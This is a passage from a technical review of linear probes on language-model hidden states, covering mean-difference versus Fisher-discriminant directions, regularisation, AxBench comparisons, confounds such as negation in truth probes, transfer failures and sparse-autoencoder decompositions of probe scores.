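The discriminant follows Yao and colleagues' rule for probes, so its scores stay the same when the coordinates are rescaled. The mean difference follows their rule for added vectors, so rescaling generally changes its scores, which therefore depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each coordinate.

For each pair of models, Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit linear maps in both directions between the two models' hidden states. To use LLaMA's probe w in Gemma, for example, they in effect mapped Gemma's hidden states into LLaMA's space and scored them there. If M is the map from Gemma to LLaMA, this amounts to using the vector Mᵀw in Gemma.

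Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the amount by which the target model's own probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. When the researchers instead carried w forward as if it were a difference between two hidden states, the probes in the four transfers into Gemma kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative value means the probe did worse than chance.

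The figure of 81–91% somewhat overstates how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

The example assumed that we know Σ exactly, but in practice we have to estimate it. If a hidden state has 4,000 entries, Δμ also has 4,000 and Σ has about 8 million distinct ones. Sadeghi and Becker estimated both from 2,944 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, in both cases fewer texts than h has entries.

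Each text adds only one deviation δ to the estimate, and the deviations within each class sum to zero. The matrix estimated from 1,000 reviews therefore has rank at most 998. The estimated variance is zero in all the remaining directions, so Σ has no inverse and the discriminant formula cannot be used.

The standard remedy is to add a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of Σ:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

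where I is the identity matrix. This raises the variance in every direction by λ, so none of the variances is zero. It also limits how strongly the formula favours directions with little variance. In a direction with variance e, the discriminant divides the component of Δμ by e, whereas w_λ divides it by e + λ. If two directions have variances of 0.01 and 100, the discriminant amplifies the first 10,000 times as much as the second. With λ = 1, the ratio is 101/1.01 = 100.

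As λ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and less, and w_λ turns towards Δμ. The formula therefore describes a family of directions with the discriminant at one end and the mean difference at the other. In the two-coordinate example, w_λ is proportional to (1, −1.6/(1 + λ)):

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −1.6) | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.8) | 0.84 |
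| 3 | (1, −0.4) | 0.80 |
| 15 | (1, −0.1) | 0.77 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

A smaller λ is always better here only because Σ is exact. When the estimate of Σ is singular, Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ shrinks to zero, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every training text's deviation from its class mean, rather than the true discriminant. All training texts of a class get the same score along this direction, so the classes look perfectly separated. New texts vary along it, however, so their scores can overlap.

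The right λ depends on the scale of the hidden states, which differs greatly between LLaMA and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure λ in units of τ, the average diagonal entry of Σ. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to one with variance τ in every direction.

### When a logistic probe gives a different direction

One reason a trained logistic probe can differ from the discriminant is that the two classes may have different covariances. The quadratic terms in the log-odds then don't cancel, so no linear score equals the log-odds exactly, and the two methods approximate them differently.

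Another reason is the shortage of examples. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, some hyperplane can almost always separate the two classes of training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once w and b separate the classes, multiplying both by a number greater than 1 lowers the logistic loss, so without a penalty on large weights, w grows without limit. As it grows, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the texts closest to the boundary, so the direction of w tends towards the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest texts. Moving a text that is far from the boundary further away changes Δμ and Σ, but not the maximum-margin direction.

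A strong penalty on large weights keeps the probe close to the direction of the mean difference, as does stopping training very early. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and b = 0 with classes of equal size, so that p = ½ for every text. The first step of gradient descent then moves w in proportion to Σᵢ(yᵢ − ½)hᵢ. This sum equals (n/4)Δμ, so the first step is along the mean difference.

Two papers that report results for "a linear probe" may therefore have used quite different directions. Sadeghi and Becker note that their results concern the family w_λ, not trained probes.

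### A large gain from the covariance correction

Sadeghi and Becker computed w_λ for 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and for Δμ itself. They then measured AUROC on held-out texts for truthfulness and sentiment in their three models. The best λ was at or near τ in all six cases, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98. At Δμ it was only 0.60–0.89. (Steering, by contrast, worked best with directions closer to Δμ.)

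They chose the best λ on the same texts they used to measure these AUROCs, but this can't explain the gap. In the earlier comparison with pooling, they chose λ on separate texts, and the last-token AUROCs were nearly the same as these.

The best λ depends on the concept and the text. At other layers, λ = τ remained among the best choices for truthfulness, while the best values for sentiment were mostly between τ and 10τ. Replacing the full reviews with their first 24 words and a short closing phrase raised the best λ for sentiment in LLaMA from 3τ to 32τ.

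Gemma had the lowest AUROCs with Δμ as the direction, 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Δμ along directions unrelated to the concept. Sampling noise could produce such a component. Suppose one coordinate has a real class difference of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and another has no real difference but a standard deviation of 1,000. With 500 texts per class, the sample means of the second coordinate will typically differ by about 1,000 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 63 by chance.

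The estimate of Δμ would then be roughly (10, 63), and its AUROC on new texts would be close to 0.5. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the discriminant divides each entry by the variance of that coordinate, which gives weights of 0.4 and 0.00006 and an AUROC of 0.92. A real but irrelevant difference between the two sets of texts could have a similar effect, and the published results don't show which of these happened in Gemma.

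### Equal performance in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison covering 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, found that the mean difference did as well as any other method. Each concept had 144 training texts, each made up of an instruction and a reply. GPT-4o mini wrote half of the replies and worked the concept into them, and the other half were ordinary replies from the model under study. The test texts also included difficult negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

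The models were the instruction-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, with two layers from each. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the 500 concepts and the four combinations of model and layer. Two of the methods use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions, called features, from unlabelled text.

| Method | Source of the direction or score | AUROC |
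|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Difference between the mean hidden states of tokens | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Logistic regression on tokens | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Joint training for detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Sparse autoencoder, labels used | Feature with the best AUROC on the training texts | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Word counts, without any hidden states | 0.914 |
| LAT | Main axis of variation among differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
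| Sparse autoencoder, no labels used | Feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 |
| PCA | Main axis of variation among texts with the concept | 0.652 |

The differences among the first three were not statistically significant. The mean difference also still performed well when positive texts were rare. After Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, its F1 was 0.71–0.79, compared with 0.68–0.73 for the linear probe.

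PCA and LAT do much worse because the direction in which hidden states vary most may not separate the classes. In the two-coordinate example, the main axis of variation within a class is about (1, 0.43). Projecting onto this axis adds the shared noise instead of cancelling it, and the resulting AUROC is 0.73, lower than even the mean difference achieves.

### Why the two studies differ

In AxBench, a logistic probe trained on the benchmark's data was no better than the mean difference. AxBench did not test the Fisher discriminant, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that correcting for covariance helps. Its experiments also differed from those behind that finding in several ways that could favour the mean difference.

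The texts are probably an important part of the explanation. Word counts alone had an AUROC of 0.914 in AxBench, so most of its concepts are easy to detect from the vocabulary. True and false answers to the same TruthfulQA question often share most of their words, and the difference between them may be small compared with the other variation in the hidden state. Cancelling that variation matters more when the difference is small. This explanation seems less convincing for sentiment, because Yelp reviews contain many words that express it directly.

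Sadeghi and Becker used one hidden state per text, at the last token, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on every token and gave each token the label of its whole text, so even "the" counts as a positive example in a reply about the Golden Gate Bridge. Such labels could hurt a logistic probe, which has to fit each token's label, while the mean difference averages over all the tokens.

They then combined the scores of each text's tokens into one score. Their paper describes this step in one place as taking the maximum and in another as taking the mean. If they took the mean, some of the noise in individual tokens would cancel without any correction for covariance.

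The amount of data may also have mattered. AxBench had only 144 texts per concept. These contain many more tokens, but tokens from the same text are far from independent. Two means are much easier to estimate from so few texts than a covariance matrix or a good logistic probe. Sadeghi and Becker had about 7 to 20 times as many texts per concept, which gave them a better estimate of Σ.

Since the two studies also used different models, their results can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Testing the family w_λ on the AxBench texts, with both kinds of pooling and different numbers of examples, would separate the effects of most of them. For a new concept, it seems sensible to start with Δμ if there are only a few dozen texts. With enough labelled texts to set some aside for validation, one can use those to compare Δμ with w_λ at several values of λ.

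## When a high score tracks something else

Choosing a direction by its AUROC on validation texts works only if a direction that tracks something other than the concept would score poorly on those texts. An estimator uses whatever separates the two labelled classes. If the true sentences in a dataset are mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about animals, Δμ will contain a component that separates cities from animals. Differences in vocabulary, length, prompt format and the probability of the text can enter the direction in the same way. Validation texts from the same source share these differences, so the AUROC stays high.

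Truth probes have had such confounds before. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, recount that the outputs of one early probe correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Other researchers found that such probes failed on negated sentences, even when the training data included some.

### A "truth" direction that detects negation

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 for an affirmative sentence and −3 for one containing "not". A researcher collects true affirmative sentences and makes false ones by inserting "not". "Tokyo is in Japan" has the hidden state (1, 3), and "Tokyo is not in Japan" has (−1, −3). The mean difference is (2, 6), which has the same direction as w = (1, 3). The AUROC of w is 1 on new sentences made the same way.

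A balanced set contains all four combinations of truth and form:

| Sentence | Label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Tokyo is not in Japan | false | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | (−1, 3) | 8 |
| Tokyo is not in Poland | true | (1, −3) | −8 |

Changing the truth of a sentence while keeping its form moves the score by 2, while adding "not" without changing the truth moves it by 18. The AUROC over all four sentences is still 0.75, which could be mistaken for the result of a moderately good truth probe, so it helps to also report each group's average score. Refitting on the balanced set solves the problem here, because the true sentences now average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0), which ignores "not".

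A direction that measured whether the city and country in a sentence belong together would do well on affirmative sentences but get negated ones wrong, as text probability does in Marks and Tegmark's data. Affirmative sentences alone would therefore not be enough to distinguish it from a direction that measures truth.

### Random labels, word counts and matched pairs

One could adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task to city sentences by giving each country a random label. A probe that predicts these labels on new sentences has memorised which label goes with each country, so it could also exploit a chance surplus of true sentences about Japan. But this control can't expose the direction that detects "not", because a probe could fail on the random labels and still detect that word, which appears more often in one class than the other.

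Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on true and false sentences about the classes of animals. The AUROCs on held-out sentences were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. The high scores therefore depended on something the trained model had learned, but this could have been which words belong together rather than truth.

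A word-only baseline, like the word counts in AxBench, predicts the labels without using hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares such a baseline with probes that detect harmful requests. The probes clearly outperformed the baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

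Leaving out part of the input can also help show what a high score tracks. Labels in the SNLI dataset record whether a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis, but some of them can be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis alone. Schouten and colleagues found that an unsupervised probe reached 63% accuracy there without responding to the premise.

Matched pairs hold everything constant except the concept. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) built 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements that differed by a negation. The word "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so guessing from that word alone would be right only about 53% of the time. As a control, they replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the contrast in meaning but keeps the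 sentences' form.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fits a probe without truth labels. It appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction along which the two probabilities sum to 1. An index measured how far the probe accepted or rejected both statements of a pair. In the larger models, this index changed by 0.32 on average when "ttt" replaced "not", but by only 0.07 between pairs made by negation and a mixed set that also contained rephrased pairs. This suggests that the probe responded to negation rather than to the surrounding words, at least in the cases analysed, which all had an accuracy of at least 62.5%.

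Researchers can balance only the confounds they think of, but a dataset built differently by other people may expose the rest. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a text's writer knows the language. The probes' average agreement with the assigned grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.587 on texts from the training collections to 0.379 on texts from other collections, and their lead over a baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper argues that the probes had overfitted to features such as language and topic.

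### Negation, "and", "or" and question answering

Bao and colleagues asked whether a direction fitted on simple statements still separates true from false when the statements take a different form. For each of six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, they fitted probes at the final token of affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

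| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend with model capability is clear, but the criterion for success is very lenient. An almost useless probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. An AUROC of 0.1 would count as a failure, but it would be informative because it would mean that the direction reliably ranks negated sentences the wrong way round, as a direction that tracks which words belong together would.

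In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on the simple statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though their AUROCs were lower for "or" on three topics. They also transferred to question answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

As a practical test, Bao and colleagues had the model answer trivia questions and kept the answers that a probe rated as probably true. Accuracy rose from 55% among all the answers to 64% among the 80% they kept. By these figures, the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The filter helped, but it fell far short of the perfect separation on the animal sentences.

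All these comparisons use accuracy or AUROC. Bao and colleagues did not measure the angle between directions fitted on affirmative and negated statements, or check whether the same examples stayed at the top of the ranking.

### The same statement in a different context

Schouten and colleagues kept the direction fixed and changed the text before the statement. They used school science questions with supporting facts as premises, and read the score at the words that called an answer correct or incorrect. In Llama-2-7B, they trained a logistic probe on questions without premises. Its average output moved in the right direction, from 0.50 without premises to 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

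Irrelevant text changed the logistic probe's output about as much as the real premises did. The change was 1.04 times as large with random characters in place of the premises, and 0.90 times as large with unrelated premises. For a mean-difference vector, these ratios were 0.68 and 0.79. Training on texts with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58 for the logistic probe and to 0.51 and 0.61 for the mean-difference vector, which is still a large effect for text that has no bearing on the answer.

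In this experiment, the score of each statement changed while w stayed constant. A probe could be very accurate on plain statements and still give misleading scores inside a long conversation.

The direction may also change. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) fits truth vectors with and without context and compares their angle and length. Adding context generally made the vectors longer, so the true and false averages were further apart. A direction fitted without context might then still rank statements correctly, while its old threshold misclassifies many of them.

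### Correct and incorrect programs

Code allows a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it works. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) fitted directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of one correct and one failing program. They then used the score to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over all the settings they tried.

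| Source of the fitting pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another set of programming tasks | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks generated by a language model | 22% | 42% |

The source of the fitting pairs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, far more than the choice of model or the method used to construct the direction. It accounted for only 18% on HumanEval.

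Whether the score was better read at the last token or from an average over the program depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction succeeded 71–77% of the time when Ribeiro and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the program, and 48–54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64% for the average.

They suspected that incidental differences between the programs, such as variable names and style, were weakening the direction. So they made matched pairs by adding a single bug to a correct program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and kept only the altered programs that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. When it was used to choose among the benchmark's own candidates, its accuracy was 19.6%, which is below chance.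 A direction fitted to the benchmark's original pairs reached 56.7%. On HumanEval, switching from the original pairs to the matched ones lowered accuracy much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

Part of the failure came from the choice of layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on benchmark programs instead of the matched pairs, accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even at its best layer, the direction from matched pairs reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction from the original pairs. Accuracy and the best layer both changed substantially, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not report the angle between the two directions.

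Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of it is a different task from judging an independent attempt. So matched pairs can make a concept too narrow even as they remove confounds.

The original pairs may also contain a confound. Their correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, while language models wrote the failing ones. A direction that detected who wrote a program would separate these pairs, and would also do well in the selection test if the correct and failing candidates differed in origin in the same way. Using correct and incorrect programs written by the same language model would rule this out.

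### Similar AUROC, different rankings

Two directions can have the same AUROC and still rank different texts highest for a concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied questions that people ask to make a point rather than to get an answer. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, each labelled rhetorical or informational. They reduced the last-token states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to 64 dimensions and fitted three linear probes: a mean-difference vector, a logistic classifier and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a wide margin.

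The two trained classifiers found almost the same direction. On the Twitter data, their AUROC was close to 0.9 at the best layers, compared with about 0.8 for the mean difference. On Reddit, all three methods performed similarly. Even so, when each method's top 20% of examples were compared, the mean difference and the trained probes had only about 40% in common (a Jaccard index of about 0.25).

Fitting on Twitter instead of Reddit changed the direction and the ranking of examples much more than the AUROC. Directions fitted on one dataset had an AUROC of about 0.7–0.8 on the other, only a modest drop. But the cosine between the two directions was typically 0.2–0.4, and the Jaccard index of their top 20% of examples often fell below 0.2. At 0.2, the two lists share a third of their examples, while two random lists would share a fifth.

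The low cosine is weaker evidence than the rankings, because trained weights depend on the noise in each dataset as well as on the concept. Using a separate 64-dimensional space for each dataset could lower the cosine further. The rankings avoid this problem because both directions scored the same texts.

In Qwen3-32B, the Reddit mean-difference vector gave its highest scores to long arguments in which questions introduced each new step. The Twitter vector's highest scores went to short expressions of surprise and throwaway jokes, though its second-highest example was a real request for information. The top 1% of Reddit examples averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit vector and 126 when ranked by the Twitter vector. These are only a handful of texts, but the directions could partly measure length.

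### One concept, many vectors

A probe's direction also varies when the texts come from a single source. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each of 16 concepts, such as birds and towns. For each concept, they trained 1,000 logistic probes on last-token states, each using a new random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts. In three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the cosine between two probes for the same concept was mostly about 0.8 to 0.9. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees.

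Zhao and colleagues therefore propose describing a concept by a Gaussian distribution of vectors. Its mean and variance in each coordinate are those of the 1,000 probes, and they treat the coordinates as independent to keep the model simple. Vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the mean had cosines above 0.93 with one another, and they usually classified texts as accurately as the original probes or slightly better.

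Averaging probably explains much of this. If many vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c, the cosine between each vector and their mean is about √c. For c = 0.85, this is about 0.92, within the range that Zhao and colleagues found between the original and sampled vectors. Averaging also cancels some of the noise from the choice of training texts, so a small gain in accuracy is unsurprising.

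The distribution shows how much a direction depends on which texts were sampled. It doesn't show how much the direction would change with a different dataset, because every probe came from the same pool. If all the positive texts in the pool shared an irrelevant feature, all 1,000 probes could contain it, and their agreement would make the wrong direction look reliable. Fitting vectors to several independently built datasets would measure uncertainty better. Noël's 36 directions, which came from different wordings of a prompt, are closer to this.

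### Why a direction fails to transfer

When a direction fails on new texts, the probe may have learned a proxy, such as the word "not" or text length, that no longer correlates with the concept. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept differently in the new setting, even though the probe identified it correctly in the original one. A lower AUROC alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

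One can test for a proxy within the original setting by using examples that separate it from the concept, as the four Tokyo sentences do. If the score follows the word "not" in those sentences, the probe learned a proxy, regardless of how it performs in other settings. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does something similar by comparing a concept vector with one trained to detect features that only correlate with the concept.

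Another test is to fit a direction on data from the new setting, with the known confounds balanced, and apply it to the old setting. In the Tokyo example, the flawed direction (1, 3) fails on the balanced sentences, but the direction fitted to those sentences, (1, 0), also works on the original ones. The model therefore had a shared representation of truth that the first probe did not isolate.

A model might store the truth of affirmative sentences in one coordinate and the truth of negated sentences in another. A direction fitted to either kind would then perform at chance on the other, even though neither direction uses a proxy for truth. If transfer fails both ways after careful balancing, this favours separate coordinates over a proxy. Fitting one probe to both kinds of sentence would not distinguish the two explanations, because the probe could add the two directions together.

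Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the models, because the same sentences and probes gave better results in more capable ones. Their measurements of Llama-2-7B partly support this. In five of the six topics, true and false statements hardly separated at any layer when affirmative, negated and joined statements were pooled. But probes trained on the same sentences could also track a proxy in one model and truth in another, depending on which varies more in the hidden states. Fitting on negated statements and testing on affirmative ones would help to decide between these explanations.

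Keeping the texts fixed and changing only the model gives the clearest evidence that a representation has changed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, further training turned the direction for harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, yet the original probe kept a similar AUROC. However, a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. If only the threshold fails, a few labelled examples from the new setting may be enough to correct it, but if the ranking fails, a new direction is needed.

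## Splitting a score into sparse features

To check whether a concept score's direction measures the concept or a confound, researchers split the score into parts that a person can inspect. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few of its learned features.

### From activations to contributions

An SAE works in two steps, for which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard formulas. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

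fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector that detects the feature, cᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds a bias vector b:

ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most activations at 0. The match is never perfect, so an error ε = h − ĥ remains. Substituting h = ĥ + ε into the concept score gives

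w·h = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·ε

This equation holds exactly for any SAE, even a bad one, because ε contains whatever the features miss. Each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the concept direction, w·dᵢ. For example, a text might have these values:

| Part of the score | Alignment | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
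| Feature C | −0.2 | 5 | −1 |
| Bias, w·b | | | 0.5 |
| Error, w·ε | | | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | | **6.2** |

Feature A has the highest alignment but adds nothing to the score, because it is inactive on this text. Most of the score comes from feature B. Features should therefore be ranked separately by alignment and by contribution. Alignment also depends on the length of dᵢ, which is arbitrary. Doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ doubles the alignment without changing the contribution, so alignments are comparable only between decoder directions of equal length.

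A feature that contributes a lot to a text's score may not explain much of why that text scores higher or lower than others. Suppose features A, B and C have average activations of 4, 18 and 5 over a set of reference texts. Relative to that average, their contributions to this text's score are 0.9 × (0 − 4) = −3.6, 0.3 × (20 − 18) = 0.6 and −0.2 × (5 − 5) = 0. Feature B adds only slightly more to this text's score than it does on average, while the absence of feature A pulls the score well below average.

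The same reasoning applies to the gap between the average scores of two classes:

w·Δμ = Σ Δfᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·Δε

Here Δfᵢ is the difference between the feature's average activations in the two classes, and Δε is the difference between the average errors. The bias cancels. A feature that is equally active in true and false sentences can make up most of each sentence's score and still contribute nothing to this gap.

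### Two rankings for one truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared rankings of this kind for a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They read the direction at layer 20 on the final token of prompts that told the model to answer factual statements incorrectly. To estimate w, they regressed the hidden states on two labels, whether the statement was true and whether it contained a negation, and kept the coefficient vector for truth. This direction had an AUROC of 0.98.

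One study ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by the size of w·dᵢ, which ignores the feature activations fᵢ. It then learned a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature so that Σ aᵢfᵢ(w·dᵢ) would match the probe's scores, with a penalty on the total weight. Only 30 features ended with a weight above 0.5. The 16 features with the highest learned weights included only three of the top 16 from the first ranking, and deleting them changed the model's answers almost three times as often as deleting the top 16 from the first ranking. The fit had no separate term for the bias, so some of the 16 features with the highest learned weights may have been selected mainly because they supply a constant.

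For a logistic probe, even the ranking of features by alignment may not be stable. Tiwari and colleagues trained probes on the same task with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the top 30 features changed. Of the top 30 for the probe with no penalty, about 23 remained with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest. A description of which features a probe uses is therefore incomplete unless it includes the penalty.

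*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) shows that passing w itself through the SAE's encoder gives a misleading decomposition. Concept vectors are much shorter than hidden states, so the encoder's offsets largely determine which features become active, and the result resembles that for a vector of zeros. Lengthening w doesn't fix this, because subtracting one class mean from the other removes components that ordinary hidden states share. The ReLU also rules out the negative activations that a feature counting against the concept would need. The alignments w·dᵢ avoid these problems because they don't use the encoder.

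### Is a concept direction a feature?

Averaging the split of h over each class and subtracting gives

Δμ = Σ Δfᵢdᵢ + Δε

A mean-difference vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, with weights Δfᵢ, plus an error. Researchers disagree about how many of these terms matter. If a concept is a single feature, one Δfᵢ should be much larger than the others, and that feature's activation should classify texts about as well as the whole direction, even on new kinds of text. If a concept is a mixture of many features, a probe should become more accurate as it receives more of them. Datasets that mix the features in different proportions should also produce different directions, which would help explain why directions fitted to different datasets can have low cosine similarity.

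Under both views, a single number, w·h, can measure the concept. Another view is that some concepts need several dimensions. For example, a position on a circle of weekdays takes two coordinates. For such a concept, a probe with two scores should do better than any probe with one, and deleting a single direction should leave some of the information in place.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports cases that seem to fit the single-feature view. In Gemma-2-9B, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The feature responded more strongly to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 other languages, and didn't respond to the French one at all. It looks much more like a feature for an English expression than for the concept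 of a living room.

Other concepts had no comparably good feature. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.78 and, according to its automatic description, responded to strings of numbers. In AxBench, too, the best single feature chosen with labels was slightly worse on average than the mean difference.

When there are more features than dimensions, the score for one feature in a mixture can depend on the others. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane and no two are parallel. Only the zero vector in that plane is orthogonal to two of them, so any nonzero direction w used to score the third also picks up at least one of the others. Training can balance these unwanted contributions for the combinations in its data, but they may not balance for a new combination.

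*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes on synthetic data in which two concepts each occur with a third during training but occur together only in the test. The probes fail on this new pair when there are more concepts than dimensions. The paper instead recommends sparse coding, which solves for the few active features separately for each hidden state.

A list of active features may also be a poor summary of what a text means. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the set of active features did not change in proportion. So the split of a score is exact, but its terms need not correspond to separate human concepts.

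### Cones for simple facts

Some recent evidence suggests that models represent truth in several dimensions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They looked for a cone, the set of all sums Σ λᵢvᵢ where the vᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors and no λᵢ is negative.

They trained the vectors by gradient descent with three aims. Adding a vector to the hidden states of a false statement should change the answer to "Yes". Deleting the component along that vector from the hidden states of a true statement should change the answer to "No". Neither change should affect how the model continues unrelated instructions. They then sampled 64 random directions from each cone and measured what percentage of the model's correct answers became incorrect after deletion. The table gives the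 average for cones of one to five dimensions.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that truth has a cone of at least five dimensions in models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their results show that many different directions can switch the answers, but not that the concept needs several dimensions. A single direction already switched 98.6% to 100% of the answers, which left almost nothing for further dimensions to add.

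Some directions in these cones may also not concern truth. The training rewarded vectors that produced "Yes" when added and "No" when deleted, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would meet both aims. Testing the same vectors with reversed instructions, under which the correct answer to a true statement is "No", would show whether they affect truth judgments or only favor "Yes".

A feature's effect can have a different number of dimensions from its representation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) deleted individual features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the output logits changed. Few features had effects along one consistent direction. Features for static information, such as factual attributes, often had effects in several directions, while features for operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects. So a concept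 direction might not have one predictable effect even if it matched a single feature exactly.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled than one trained on the raw hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, applying both kinds of probe at the last token. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on those features' activations.

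To test whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation texts, repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates, and compared the AUROCs on test texts. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on the validation texts for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. They also found no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes when labels were randomly flipped, and also on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

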